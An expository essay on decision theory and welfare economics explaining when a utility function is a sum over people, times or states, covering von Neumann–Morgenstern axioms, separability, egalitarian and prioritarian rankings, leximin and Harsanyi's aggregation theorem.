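# When a utility function is a sum over people or times, and when it is only a single number

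## Orderings, utility functions and sums

In decision theory, economics and ethics, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The idea owes much of its standing to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences between risky options meet four conditions ranks those options exactly as if by expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People usually mean this kind of ranking when they say that a rational agent maximises expected utility.

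The theorem does not show that the number for a whole outcome is a sum over people or times, though many people picture it that way. Some utility functions are such sums, like that of a utilitarian who adds up everybody's wellbeing or a saver who adds up the satisfactions of successive years. But a ranking can meet all four conditions even if its numbers are not sums of this kind. Getting a sum requires further premises, which are much easier to dispute.

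### From an ordering to a number

An ordering of outcomes is complete if, for any two of them, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A. Both properties can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. One defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a person has A and finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. That person should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back.

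If there are finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ordering always has a scalar representation, which assigns each outcome one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Numbering the outcomes from worst to best gives such a representation. These numbers represent only the order, so averaging them makes no sense. If four outcomes are numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5, the middle two average 3 and the other two average 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

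Von Neumann and Morgenstern got more informative numbers by ranking lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Their first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, says that if A is the worst of three options, C the best and B in between, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. People tend to object that no chance of ten dollars could make up for a risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

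The fourth axiom, independence, does most of the work. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with that same probability and otherwise C. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain the appeal with a coin. Heads brings C whatever one chose, so the choice makes a difference only on tails, and on tails B is at least as good. (The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people nonetheless depart from the axiom.)

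The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if it has an expected-utility representation. This means that some function u gives each outcome a number, and one lottery ranks above another exactly when the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers is higher.

A utility function can be built from a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, since any two numbers will do as long as Cardiff's is higher. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the two offers are equally attractive. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. We can now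 rank any lotteries over the three holidays by their expected utility. An even chance of Amsterdam or Bangkok has an expected utility of 0.375, so it ranks just below a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 60 per cent chance of Amsterdam, which has 0.4.

If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The function is unique except for its unit and its zero, like a temperature scale. For the same reason, two people's numbers are not on a common scale. Two travellers may both have Bangkok at 3/4 even if one dreads Amsterdam and longs for Cardiff while the other barely minds where they go. Adding their numbers together requires an assumption that is not part of the theorem.

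The construction did not depend on what a week in Bangkok consists of, so the outcomes could also have been three whole societies or three complete histories of the world. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who study agents that make many decisions in a row, treat an agent's entire path as a single outcome. They observe that the four axioms alone allow any ordering of the paths. In a version of their example that uses rooms instead of abstract states, an agent passes through one of two rooms into a hallway and leaves by one of two doors. It may prefer the left door if it came through the left room and the right door if it came through the right one. This agent has a utility function, but the number assigned to a path need not be the sum of a number for the room and a number for the door.

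### When the number is a sum

A ranking can be represented by a sum over parts only if it meets certain conditions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets these out in *Separability*, a chapter of his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, using the example of someone looking for a flat who cares about size, location and rent. Suppose 40 square metres counts for 1, a central location for 2 and a rent of £500 for −1. A flat with all three features then scores 2. This is an additive representation, a scalar representation in which an outcome's number is a sum of terms that each depend on only one part. The parts here are features of a flat, but they could also be people or times.

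Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two outcomes that differ in only one part never depends on the parts they share. A preference for lower rent meets this condition if a person always prefers the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location. A taste for variety violates it, as in the example in Fishburn's *Utility Theory* (1968) of a diner who wants lobster tomorrow if tonight's meal is steak, and steak tomorrow if tonight's is lobster.

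Weak separability does not guarantee that a utility function can be written as a sum. Suppose that at £500 a month the flat-hunter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach, but at £400 prefers the 40 by the beach. Weak separability allows both preferences, because it only restricts comparisons in which one attribute changes, and here size and location change together. But no sum can represent both. The rent is the same on both sides of each comparison, so its term cancels. The first preference then requires the terms for "50" and "central" to add up to more than those for "40" and "beach", and the second requires them to add up to less.

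An ordering is strongly separable if its ranking of two outcomes never depends on what happens in the parts, however many, where they agree. Any ordering with an additive representation is strongly separable, because the terms for those parts cancel. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the converse, which is harder to prove, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). A complete, transitive and strongly separable ordering has an additive representation if at least three parts make a difference to it and some technical conditions hold. Roughly, each part must be able to take infinitely many levels, and the ranking must not jump as the levels shift. The sum is unique up to the choice of unit and zero, provided the same change of unit applies to every part.

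The proviso about three parts matters because, with only two, holding some parts fixed while others vary means holding just one fixed. Strong separability is then the same as weak separability, which does not guarantee a sum. A condition called double cancellation must take its place. Under this condition, if (a₁, b₁) is at least as good as (a₂, b₂), and (a₂, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₁), then (a₁, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₂). When the value of each pair is a sum, this follows from adding the first two inequalities and cancelling a₂ and b₁. For finite sets of outcomes, Fishburn reports that a sum requires an infinite family of such cancellation conditions, and Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed that no finite number of them is enough in general.

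Schwarz offers a partial defence of the claim that preferences should be strongly separable. If a list contains everything a person cares about for its own sake, then improving one item without changing the rest should make things better overall. When separability fails, he suggests, the list has probably left something out. For example, a person who likes pleasure to be steady from day to day wants steadiness as well as pleasure, so the list should include both. He may be right, but this argument uses separability as a guide to writing the list. Someone who holds an egalitarian ranking, on which the value of one person's welfare depends on how it compares with other people's, can accept that advice without giving up the ranking.

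### A sum over chances

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does involve a sum, which is where the confusion starts. According to Oxford's Uehiro Centre, John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) places goods along three dimensions: states of nature, people and times. A state of nature is a way the world may turn out that the chooser does not control. Expected utility adds only across states of nature.

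Schwarz's example of a mushroom that may be a death cap illustrates this. Someone who eats the mushroom will be satisfied if it is edible and dead if it is a death cap. Someone who leaves it will be hungry either way. If death has utility 0, satisfaction 1 and hunger 0.99, and the chance of a death cap is one in ten, then eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and leaving it has 0.99. Each term in the sum corresponds to one state of nature, and the independence axiom makes the ranking separable across states.

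A sum over states ignores how evenly utility is spread across them. A certain 10 and an even chance of −10 or 30 have the same expected utility. Someone who maximizes expected utility can still avoid risks with money, because the utilities already include the dislike of a ruinous loss. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a merchant may sensibly insure a cargo even if doing so loses money on average. In Fishburn's illustration, the merchant expects a profit of $4,000 without insurance and $3,000 with it, but insuring has an expected utility of 0.3 and not insuring −0.2.

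In *Lessons from economics* Broome complains that economists use the word "utility" ambiguously. They write the value of a state of affairs as a function W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) of people's utilities, where uᵢ is how well person i's life goes, and call the function utilitarian when it is the sum. In the theorem, u is whatever number reproduces a ranking of lotteries. If the ranking is of entire societies, u corresponds to Broome's W, and the theorem does not determine the form of W.

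*Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a 2009 post by PhilGoetz on the internet forum LessWrong, confuses the two. Average utilitarianism is the view that the better of two societies is the one with the higher average wellbeing. PhilGoetz starts from the theorem, by which a lottery's utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. A person should therefore be indifferent between giving one possible future self a utility of 10 and another 0, and giving both 5. An average utilitarian makes the same judgement about actual people. PhilGoetz argues that if the axioms are right for averaging over possible futures, they are probably right for a social utility function that aggregates over people, and that this function must then be an average too.

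PhilGoetz added that the theorem implies nothing directly about the utility of a single outcome. The argument rests on the similarity between the two kinds of averaging. The conclusion was stated less carefully in the comments: "Either become an average utilitarian; or stop defining rationality as expectation maximization."

The analogy fails at the independence axiom, as the commenter Wei Dai pointed out. Applied to people instead of chances, the axiom means that if society A is better than society B, then A plus some further people is better than B plus those same people. But someone might think a society is better the smaller the gap between its best-off and worst-off members. They would rank two people at 5 and 5 above two people at 9 and 10, since the gaps are 0 and 1. Adding a third person at 10 to each makes the gaps 5 and 1, which reverses the ranking. That way of ranking may seem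 silly, since it ignores how well off anyone is, but another commenter, gjm, was right that the translated axiom assumes what is in dispute.

The same ranking resolves PhilGoetz's dilemma. Suppose the utility of a society is minus the gap, and someone ranks lotteries over societies by expected utility. The ranking satisfies all four axioms, as any ranking by expected value does, so this person maximises expected utility without being an average utilitarian. A reply elsewhere in the thread under *average utilitarianism must be correct* made the same point about space, arguing that the theorem gives no reason to think the utility of a large region equals the sum of the utilities of the smaller regions inside it, even if each smaller region is a sphere around somebody's brain.

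Someone who accepts independence across states might have some reason to accept a similar principle across people. But an argument from the first to the second needs a premise that connects them, because only one state of nature turns out to be real, whereas the people in a society all exist together and can be better or worse off than one another. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem includes such a premise explicitly.

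### Two senses of "additive"

Even writers who distinguish the three dimensions can mean two things when they call a utility function additive over people or times. They may mean that the ranking of sure outcomes has some additive representation, which is the subject of Debreu's theorem. Or they may mean that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whose expected value ranks lotteries, is itself a sum. Fishburn treats these as separate propositions, and the second requires an additional independence assumption.

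Suppose a person receives income x this year and y next year, and ranks sure pairs (x, y) by the product xy. This ranking has an additive representation, since log x + log y puts the pairs in the same order. A "matched" lottery gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 4), and an "offset" lottery gives an even chance of (1, 4) or (4, 1). In both lotteries, each year's income is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The table gives their expected utilities under three functions, with logarithms to base 2.

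| Utility of (x, y) | Matched lottery | Offset lottery | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| log x + log y | 2 | 2 | equally good |
| xy | 8.5 | 4 | matched |
| −1/(xy) | −0.53 | −0.25 | offset |

All three functions rank sure outcomes the same way, but they rank some lotteries differently, and only the first is a sum. When utility is a sum, a lottery's expected utility depends only on the chances within each year, not on how outcomes in different years are combined, so the first function gives the two lotteries the same expected utility. A person who would hate two lean years in a row may prefer the offset lottery, and can have the third function without violating any of the four axioms. For that person, Debreu's scale differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, though each is unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

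*[Paper Note] Additive von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions* (2024) summarises a 1967 paper in which the economist Robert Pollak found a condition that limits the form of the utility function. Suppose that whenever two even-chance gambles over streams of income give the same income in some year however the coin lands, the size of that common income doesn't affect which gamble is better. Pollak proved that the utility function is then either a sum or an exponential function of a sum. All three functions in the table have one of these forms.

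To single out the sum, he needed the stronger condition that the common income must not affect which gamble is better, even when the gambles share it only on heads. Let the first gamble give (z, 4) on heads and (1, 1) on tails, and the second (z, 1) on heads and (4, 4) on tails. If utility is log x + log y, the second gamble is better for every z. If utility is xy, the expected utilities are (4z + 1)/2 and (z + 16)/2, so the second gamble is better when z is below 5 and the first is better when z is above 5.

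## Ranking unequal distributions of welfare

The parts of an outcome can also be people. Someone who cares about inequality may think the value of raising one person's welfare depends on how well off everybody else is. No sum over people represents a ranking based on this view, but we can still write the ranking down exactly, give every distribution a single number, and extend the ranking to lotteries without violating any von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

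### An egalitarian ranking in numbers

Suppose we can measure three people's welfare on a scale that lets us compare both their levels and their gains. One welfare function, which corresponds to the Gini index of inequality, multiplies the worst-off person's welfare by 5, the middle person's by 3 and the best-off person's by 1, then adds the results. Each person's weight depends on their rank, so it changes if they overtake someone. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) places this function in a family that gives the i-th best-off person a weight of i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. Setting δ to 2 produces the weights 1, 3 and 5. Setting it to 1 gives everybody the same weight, which is utilitarianism, and as δ grows the ranking approaches one that depends only on the worst-off person's welfare.

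Suppose a policy would move two of the people from 4 each to 3 and 6 without affecting the third. If the third person is also at 4, the equal distribution scores 5×4 + 3×4 + 1×4 = 36 and the unequal one scores 5×3 + 3×4 + 1×6 = 33. The table repeats the comparison for other levels of the third person's welfare.

| Third person's welfare | Score if the others have 4 and 4 | Score if the others have 3 and 6 | Which is better |
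|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 33 | 4 and 4 |
| 5.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | equally good |
| 20 | 52 | 53 | 3 and 6 |

In the first and last rows, the policy makes one person lose 1 unit at a weight of 5, which lowers the score by 5. Another person gains 2 units, and the weight on that gain depends on how much the third person has. When the third person has 4, the gainer ends up best off and the gain adds only 2 to the score. When the third person has 20, the gainer is in the middle and the gain adds 6, which outweighs the loss.

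No sum of personal terms can reproduce this, for the same reason that no sum could represent the flat-hunter's preferences. Let f, g and h be any functions of the three people's welfare. The first row requires f(4) + g(4) + h(4) to exceed f(3) + g(6) + h(4). The third person's term cancels, so f(4) + g(4) must exceed f(3) + g(6), but the last row requires the opposite.

The same score can be calculated as three times total welfare minus the sum of the gaps between each pair of people. For welfare levels of 3, 6 and 4, that is 3×13 − (3 + 1 + 2) = 33. The function is therefore still a sum, but its terms belong to pairs of people. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes the general form, in which utility is a sum of terms for groups of attributes and the groups may overlap. An additive representation is the special case in which each group contains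 one attribute. If a group may contain every attribute, any function counts as a sum, so calling a utility function a sum means little without saying what the parts are.

The Gini ranking lacks strong separability, but it has three other attractive properties. As Blackorby and colleagues note, it is impartial between people and continuous, meaning that small changes in welfare never make it jump. It also satisfies the strong Pareto principle, on which raising somebody's welfare without lowering anybody else's is always an improvement. It therefore never counts "levelling down", a loss to the better off that helps no one, as an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues also prove a theorem related to Debreu's. With three or more people, a ranking has these three properties and is strongly separable exactly when it ranks distributions by a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), with one continuous, increasing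 function g for everybody.

Some egalitarian functions satisfy fewer conditions. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, discusses one that multiplies total welfare by a measure of equality. It assigns 2 to both (1, 1) and (2, 1), so it doesn't count the first person's extra unit as an improvement. An exercise in *Separability* describes somebody who prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8) but also prefers (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether it is better for the fourth person to have 2 or 8 then depends on how much the other three have, which violates even weak separability.

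### Lotteries over distributions

Suppose someone ranks lotteries over distributions by the expected value of the Gini function. The ranking is complete and transitive because it compares numbers. It meets the continuity axiom because, as the chance of the better of two outcomes rises from 0 to 1, the expected value takes every value between those of the two outcomes. It meets independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, scales both expected values by the same positive factor and adds the same amount to each, which preserves their order.

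The distributions in the table show that a ranking can be separable across the outcomes of a gamble without being separable across people. (4, 4, 4) scores 36 and (3, 6, 4) scores 33. Suppose a fair coin gives (3, 6, 20), which scores 53, on heads and one of the first two distributions on tails. The expected score is 44.5 with (4, 4, 4) on tails and 43 with (3, 6, 4), so the equal distribution is still better. Raising the third person to 20 in both distributions reversed their ranking, but a person at 20 in the heads outcome cannot reverse it, because that outcome contributes the same amount to both expected scores.

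This difference helped persuade economists of the independence axiom. Goods that someone has together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe is worth more to the owner of a right one, but the possible results of a lottery never occur together. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until 1950, when "much brooding" over the words "mutually-exclusive" convinced him. Fishburn and Wakker treat separability across the components of an outcome as a distinct condition, conjoint independence. Samuelson's reason does not support that condition when the components are people, who do exist together.

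### Priority without comparison

Some people who want to help the worse off still rank distributions by a sum. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*, defines egalitarianism as the view that an unfair inequality between people is bad in itself, because of its unfairness. Prioritarians, by contrast, hold that a person's welfare has diminishing marginal moral value, and that this value depends only on that person's own level of welfare. They therefore rank distributions by adding up a concave function of each person's welfare, which rises more slowly as welfare increases.

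Which policy is better depends on how slowly g rises. If g(u) is the square root of u, then 3 and 6 is better than 4 and 4, by 4.18 to 4. If g(u) is −1/u, both sum to −0.5 and are equally good. If g(u) is −1/u², then 4 and 4 is better, by −0.125 to −0.139. A prioritarian can accept any of these rankings but must keep the same one whether the third person has 4 or 20, because that person adds the same term to both sums.

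Blackorby and colleagues give a reason to want this consistency. They find it natural that the welfare of people whose lives are over should not affect a choice if their birth dates, lifespans and lifetime welfare are the same under every alternative. They show that this limited form of separability can also be used to derive a sum. If the third person in the table died long ago, the Gini function makes a choice about two living people depend on whether that person's lifetime welfare was 4 or 20. An egalitarian could count only inequalities between contemporaries, but lives overlap, so it would be hard to separate one set of contemporaries from the next.

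In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that egalitarian views respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons better than prioritarian views do. A later gain can compensate a person for an earlier loss in a way that a gain to someone else cannot. If they are right, we have a reason to consider how people fare relative to one another in a theory of distributive justice.

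### Where egalitarianism begins

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, uses separability to distinguish the two views. A prioritarian value function is additively separable and an egalitarian one is not. Enflo gives a simplified version of his example, with four societies of four people:

- A is (2, 2, 2, 2) and B is (4, 1, 2, 2).
- C is (2, 2, 1, 1) and D is (4, 1, 1, 1).

In both comparisons, the options differ only in whether the first two people have 2 each or 4 and 1, so a prioritarian who ranks A above B must also rank C above D. An egalitarian might prefer A to B because A is perfectly equal, but prefer D to C because D has the higher total.

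Enflo finds this way of switching between two concerns "rather unprincipled" and doubts that only an egalitarian could do it. Martin Peterson and Sven Ove Hansson, whom Enflo cites, complain that Broome's egalitarianism is too unspecific to assess. The three-person table answers that complaint, because there a single formula with fixed weights produces a reversal. (It does not produce one in Broome's case. With four people the weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the formula prefers A to B by 32 to 27 and C to D by 20 to 19.)

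Enflo's main objection is that egalitarians and prioritarians can always use the same functions, a conclusion the economist Marc Fleurbaey had also defended. At a minimum, an egalitarian must hold that if total welfare stays the same and only two people's levels change, it is better for the gap between those two to be smaller. A prioritarian must at least hold that a benefit of a given size does more good if it goes to the worse off of two people. Suppose two people have 3 and 6, and we have one unit to give. Giving it to the worse off results in 4 and 6, and giving it to the better off results in 3 and 7. The totals are equal, but the first outcome has the smaller gap and gives the unit to the worse off, so it is better under both requirements. Enflo proves that the two requirements are equivalent in general.

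Both the Gini function and the concave sums meet these requirements. Enflo uses rank-weighted totals, such as the Gini function, as an example of prioritarianism. On this "personal" version, which Enflo attributes to the philosopher Lara Buchak, the worse off are those who have less than other people, while on the "impersonal" version they are those who have less than they would have at some higher level. Fleurbaey thinks that prioritarianism should either count as a view about relations between people or have a different name. Enflo points out that Broome presented the concave sum as egalitarian in *Weighing Goods* and as prioritarian later.

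Enflo's equivalence is correct, but it only concerns distributions with the same total, so it does not tell us how to compare 4 and 4 with 3 and 6, which add up to 8 and 9. In that comparison the Gini ranking depends on the third person's welfare, which cannot affect the ranking given by any sum. So the two kinds of ranking are different, even if Enflo and Fleurbaey are right that "egalitarian" and "prioritarian" are poor names for them. But Broome's test has the awkward consequence that someone who adopts a concave sum purely out of dislike of inequality does not count as an egalitarian.

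The philosopher Daniel Hausman defined both views by how they would distribute increases in wellbeing in *Is Equality (or Priority) Intrinsically Valuable?* (2014). His contribution to the symposium, also called *Equality versus Priority* (2015), calls the choice between them "mislabelled and misconceived". He thinks the real question is why inequalities matter apart from their effects on goals such as maximising wellbeing. He answers that reducing them serves a commitment to equality of moral status, and that someone with this commitment may resemble a prioritarian in some circumstances and not in others. If Hausman is right, we can infer little about the moral view behind a welfare function from its form, but the form still determines whether the function is a sum.

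Broome also doubts that prioritarianism is intelligible. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, explains an earlier version of this doubt, about measurement. Suppose a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's welfare. If we had measured welfare by those square roots, the same ranking would be a plain sum and its supporter would look like a utilitarian. The prioritarian therefore needs a measure of how good a life is for the person that does not depend on how much it contributes to the overall good. Rabinowicz suggests comparing changes both by how much they benefit the person and by how much that benefit adds to the overall good. The two views would then differ if one change could be a larger benefit than another but add less to the overall good. He admits that we may not be able to make such fine comparisons. By contrast, no new scale for individual welfare can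 turn the Gini ranking into a sum, because f, g and h could be any functions.

### Each person's own chances

As with the two years' incomes, multiplying two people's welfare ranks sure pairs the same way as adding the logarithms, but can rank lotteries differently. The product ranks an even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 4) above an even chance of (1, 4) or (4, 1), with expected values of 8.5 and 4, while the sum of logarithms ranks them equally.

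Both lotteries give each person an even chance of 1 or 4, so the chances are fair in both. But the first is certain to leave the two people equal and the second is certain to leave them unequal, which gives an egalitarian a reason to prefer the first. The Gini function for two people, with weights of 3 and 1, also gives the first a higher value, 10 compared with 7.

In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Fishburn found a condition, stated as indifference between special pairs of gambles, that makes a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function a sum. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives a general version, in which utility is a sum if and only if two lotteries are equally good whenever each part's outcomes have the same probabilities in both. When the parts are people, this condition means that only each person's own chances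 matter, not how one person's luck is connected with another's.

For two people the proof is short. Choose any fixed levels a and b. An even chance of (x, y) or (a, b) gives each person the same chances as an even chance of (x, b) or (a, y). If the two lotteries are equally good, then

u(x, y) + u(a, b) = u(x, b) + u(a, y),

and therefore

u(x, y) = u(x, b) + [u(a, y) − u(a, b)].

The first term on the right depends only on the first person's level x, and the bracket depends only on the second person's level y.

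Bacchus and Grove illustrate the condition with health and wealth. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. This utility function is not a sum, because two lotteries that each give an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth have different expected utilities. An even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while a lottery that makes all four outcomes equally likely has 2. A sum with 2 for health and 1 for wealth would still put the four outcomes in the same order.

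The product of two people's welfare meets a weaker condition. If we fix one person's welfare at a positive level, the ranking of gambles over the other's welfare is the same whatever that level is. Bacchus and Grove report that if every group of parts meets this condition, the utility function must be a sum or, apart from a constant, a product. The three-person Gini function fails it because changing the third person's welfare can reverse the ranking of the other two people's outcomes.

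Someone who ranks by the product is hard to place in Broome's scheme, because they rank sure distributions as a prioritarian does but prefer the lottery that guarantees equality. Broome describes two alternatives, G and H, which prioritarians must rank as equally good and egalitarians must rank with G higher. The two lotteries here follow that pattern only if a prioritarian ranks lotteries by the expected value of the sum itself. A prioritarian could instead use the expected value of some increasing function of the sum, and the product is one such function. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, avoids this ambiguity by distinguishing the ranking of lotteries from its "risk-free" version, which ranks only outcomes that are certain. The risk-free ranking can be prioritarian without settling how to rank the lotteries. Under ex ante Pareto, lotteries that are equally good for each person are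 equally good overall, so the two lotteries here would be equally good.

### Orderings that no single number represents

Almost every proposed ordering of distributions can be represented by assigning each distribution a single number. Blackorby and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the ordering is continuous and counts a gain for everybody as an improvement. Giving everybody the lowest welfare level in a distribution would be no better than the distribution itself, and giving everybody the highest would be no worse. By continuity, giving everybody some level in between would be exactly as good as the original distribution, and that level can serve as the distribution's number. Under the Gini ranking, for example, (3, 6, 4) is as good as giving everybody 33/9, or about 3.67, although its average is 4.33.

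Maximin meets these conditions even though it ranks distributions only by the welfare of the worst-off person. The lowest welfare level in a distribution can therefore serve as its utility. Many people find it hard to accept that maximin is indifferent between (3, 3) and (3, 100). Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst off, then the next, so it prefers (3, 100). It satisfies the strong Pareto principle but not continuity. Under leximin, giving both people slightly more than 3 is better than (3, 100), however small the extra amount, but giving both exactly 3 is worse.

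If welfare can take any value on a continuous scale, leximin has no scalar representation. Suppose a function u did represent it for two people. For every x between 0 and 1, leximin ranks (x, 3) above (x, 2), so there is a gap between u(x, 2) and u(x, 3). If y is higher than x, leximin also ranks (y, 2) above (x, 3), so the whole gap for y lies above the gap for x. Each gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, every x has a different one. We can put all the fractions in a numbered list, so we could also list every x. But Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1, so u cannot exist.

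The problem disappears if there are only finitely many outcomes, because we can number them from worst to best. If welfare comes in whole levels, leximin also has an additive representation. For three people, we can subtract 1/4ᵘ for each person at level u. One person at level 2 then subtracts 1/16, more than the 3/64 that three people at level 3 subtract together, so the worst off always come first. This is a prioritarian sum in which priority falls steeply as welfare rises. On a continuous scale, leximin is still strongly separable, but it has no value function and so can't be written as a sum. Perhaps for this reason, writers whom Enflo lists have classed it both as prioritarian and as egalitarian.

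Leximin ranks outcomes but not lotteries over them. Suppose two people could end up with (0, 10), (5, 5) or (5, 10), which leximin ranks in that order from worst to best. Someone who agrees with this ranking might refuse to exchange a certain (5, 5) for a gamble between (5, 10) and (0, 10), however small the risk of (0, 10). This violates the continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as (5, 5). For this person, the mixture is worse if there is any risk of (0, 10) and better if there is none. So their ranking of lotteries has no expected-utility representation, even though the numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent their ranking of the three outcomes.

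Another person could accept leximin for sure outcomes and still maximise expected utility. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.01, that person takes the gamble whenever the risk of (0, 10) is below about 1 per cent. Bringing the top two utilities closer together lowers this threshold but never to zero. Maximin is also compatible with taking risks. Someone who ranks lotteries by the expected welfare of the worst-off person would prefer a 99 per cent chance of 6 for everybody and a 1 per cent chance of 0 to a certain 5 for everybody, since the gamble's expected value is 5.94.

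## Harsanyi's theorem and the sum over people

In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem with a premise that does turn one number per outcome into a sum over people. The theorem is about several rankings of the same lotteries. Each person has a ranking, which orders the lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is also an overall ranking. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
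- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- Lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, and a lottery that is better for everyone is better overall.

The last assumption, ex ante Pareto, concerns people's chances before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. It is the only assumption that links the overall ranking to the individuals' rankings.

By the first two assumptions, each person i has a utility function uᵢ whose expected value represents their ranking, and the overall ranking has such a function W. The theorem is that, for some fixed weights aᵢ and a constant b,

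W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Harsanyi's original version assumed only that lotteries equally good for everyone are equally good overall. That is enough for a sum, but it allows negative weights, which the rest of ex ante Pareto rules out. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) also states a version in which every weight is positive, because a lottery counts as better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Broome later restated Harsanyi's result in terms of what is better for each person, rather than what each person prefers, and called it the interpersonal addition theorem.

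### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who will each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8.

We want to find W(apple, strawberry), the overall utility of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry. We can set W at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two lotteries, with Ann's fruit written first:

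- an even chance of (apple, strawberry) or (coconut, coconut)
- an even chance of (apple, coconut) or (coconut, strawberry).

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The lotteries are equally good for both people, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Their expected utilities must therefore be equal:

½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry).

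Doubling both sides gives W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

To find W(apple, coconut), we use Ann's utility of 0.6 for an apple. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, giving Ann an apple is exactly as good for both of them as giving her a 60 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. By ex ante Pareto it is also as good overall, so W(apple, coconut) = 0.6 × W(banana, coconut). In the same way, W(coconut, strawberry) = 0.8 × W(coconut, banana). If we write α for W(banana, coconut) and β for W(coconut, banana), then

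W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6α + 0.8β.

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. The same argument works for any other fruit, with the same α and β. Applying it to two bananas gives α + β = 1. If it makes no difference who gets the banana and who gets the coconut, both weights are ½ and the overall utility is 0.7.

Comparing the two lotteries is enough to show that W is a sum, as in Fishburn's condition that only each person's own chances matter. But Ann's term could still be any function of her fruit. Comparing an apple with a gamble shows that her term is her own utility multiplied by a constant.

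The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Michael Resnik with noticing in 1983 that Harsanyi had relied on this assumption without stating it. Later proofs don't need it, but without it the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ann and Bob had the same utility for every available outcome, we could move weight from one to the other without changing the total.

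### A planner who breaks only ex ante Pareto

Suppose two people's utilities are on a common scale from 0 to 1. One option gives both of them 0.5 for certain. Another gives an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so each person's expected utility is also 0.5. By ex ante Pareto, the options are equally good. But a planner who maximises the expected value of the lower utility prefers the certain option, because the worse-off person gets 0.5 under it and 0 under either outcome of the gamble.

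The planner ranks options by expected value, so the planner's ranking satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as do the two people's own rankings. The planner's ranking violates only ex ante Pareto, and without that condition the planner's utility function need not be a sum over people.

The table also includes a lottery in which the two people win or lose together, and a planner who sums the square roots of people's utilities.

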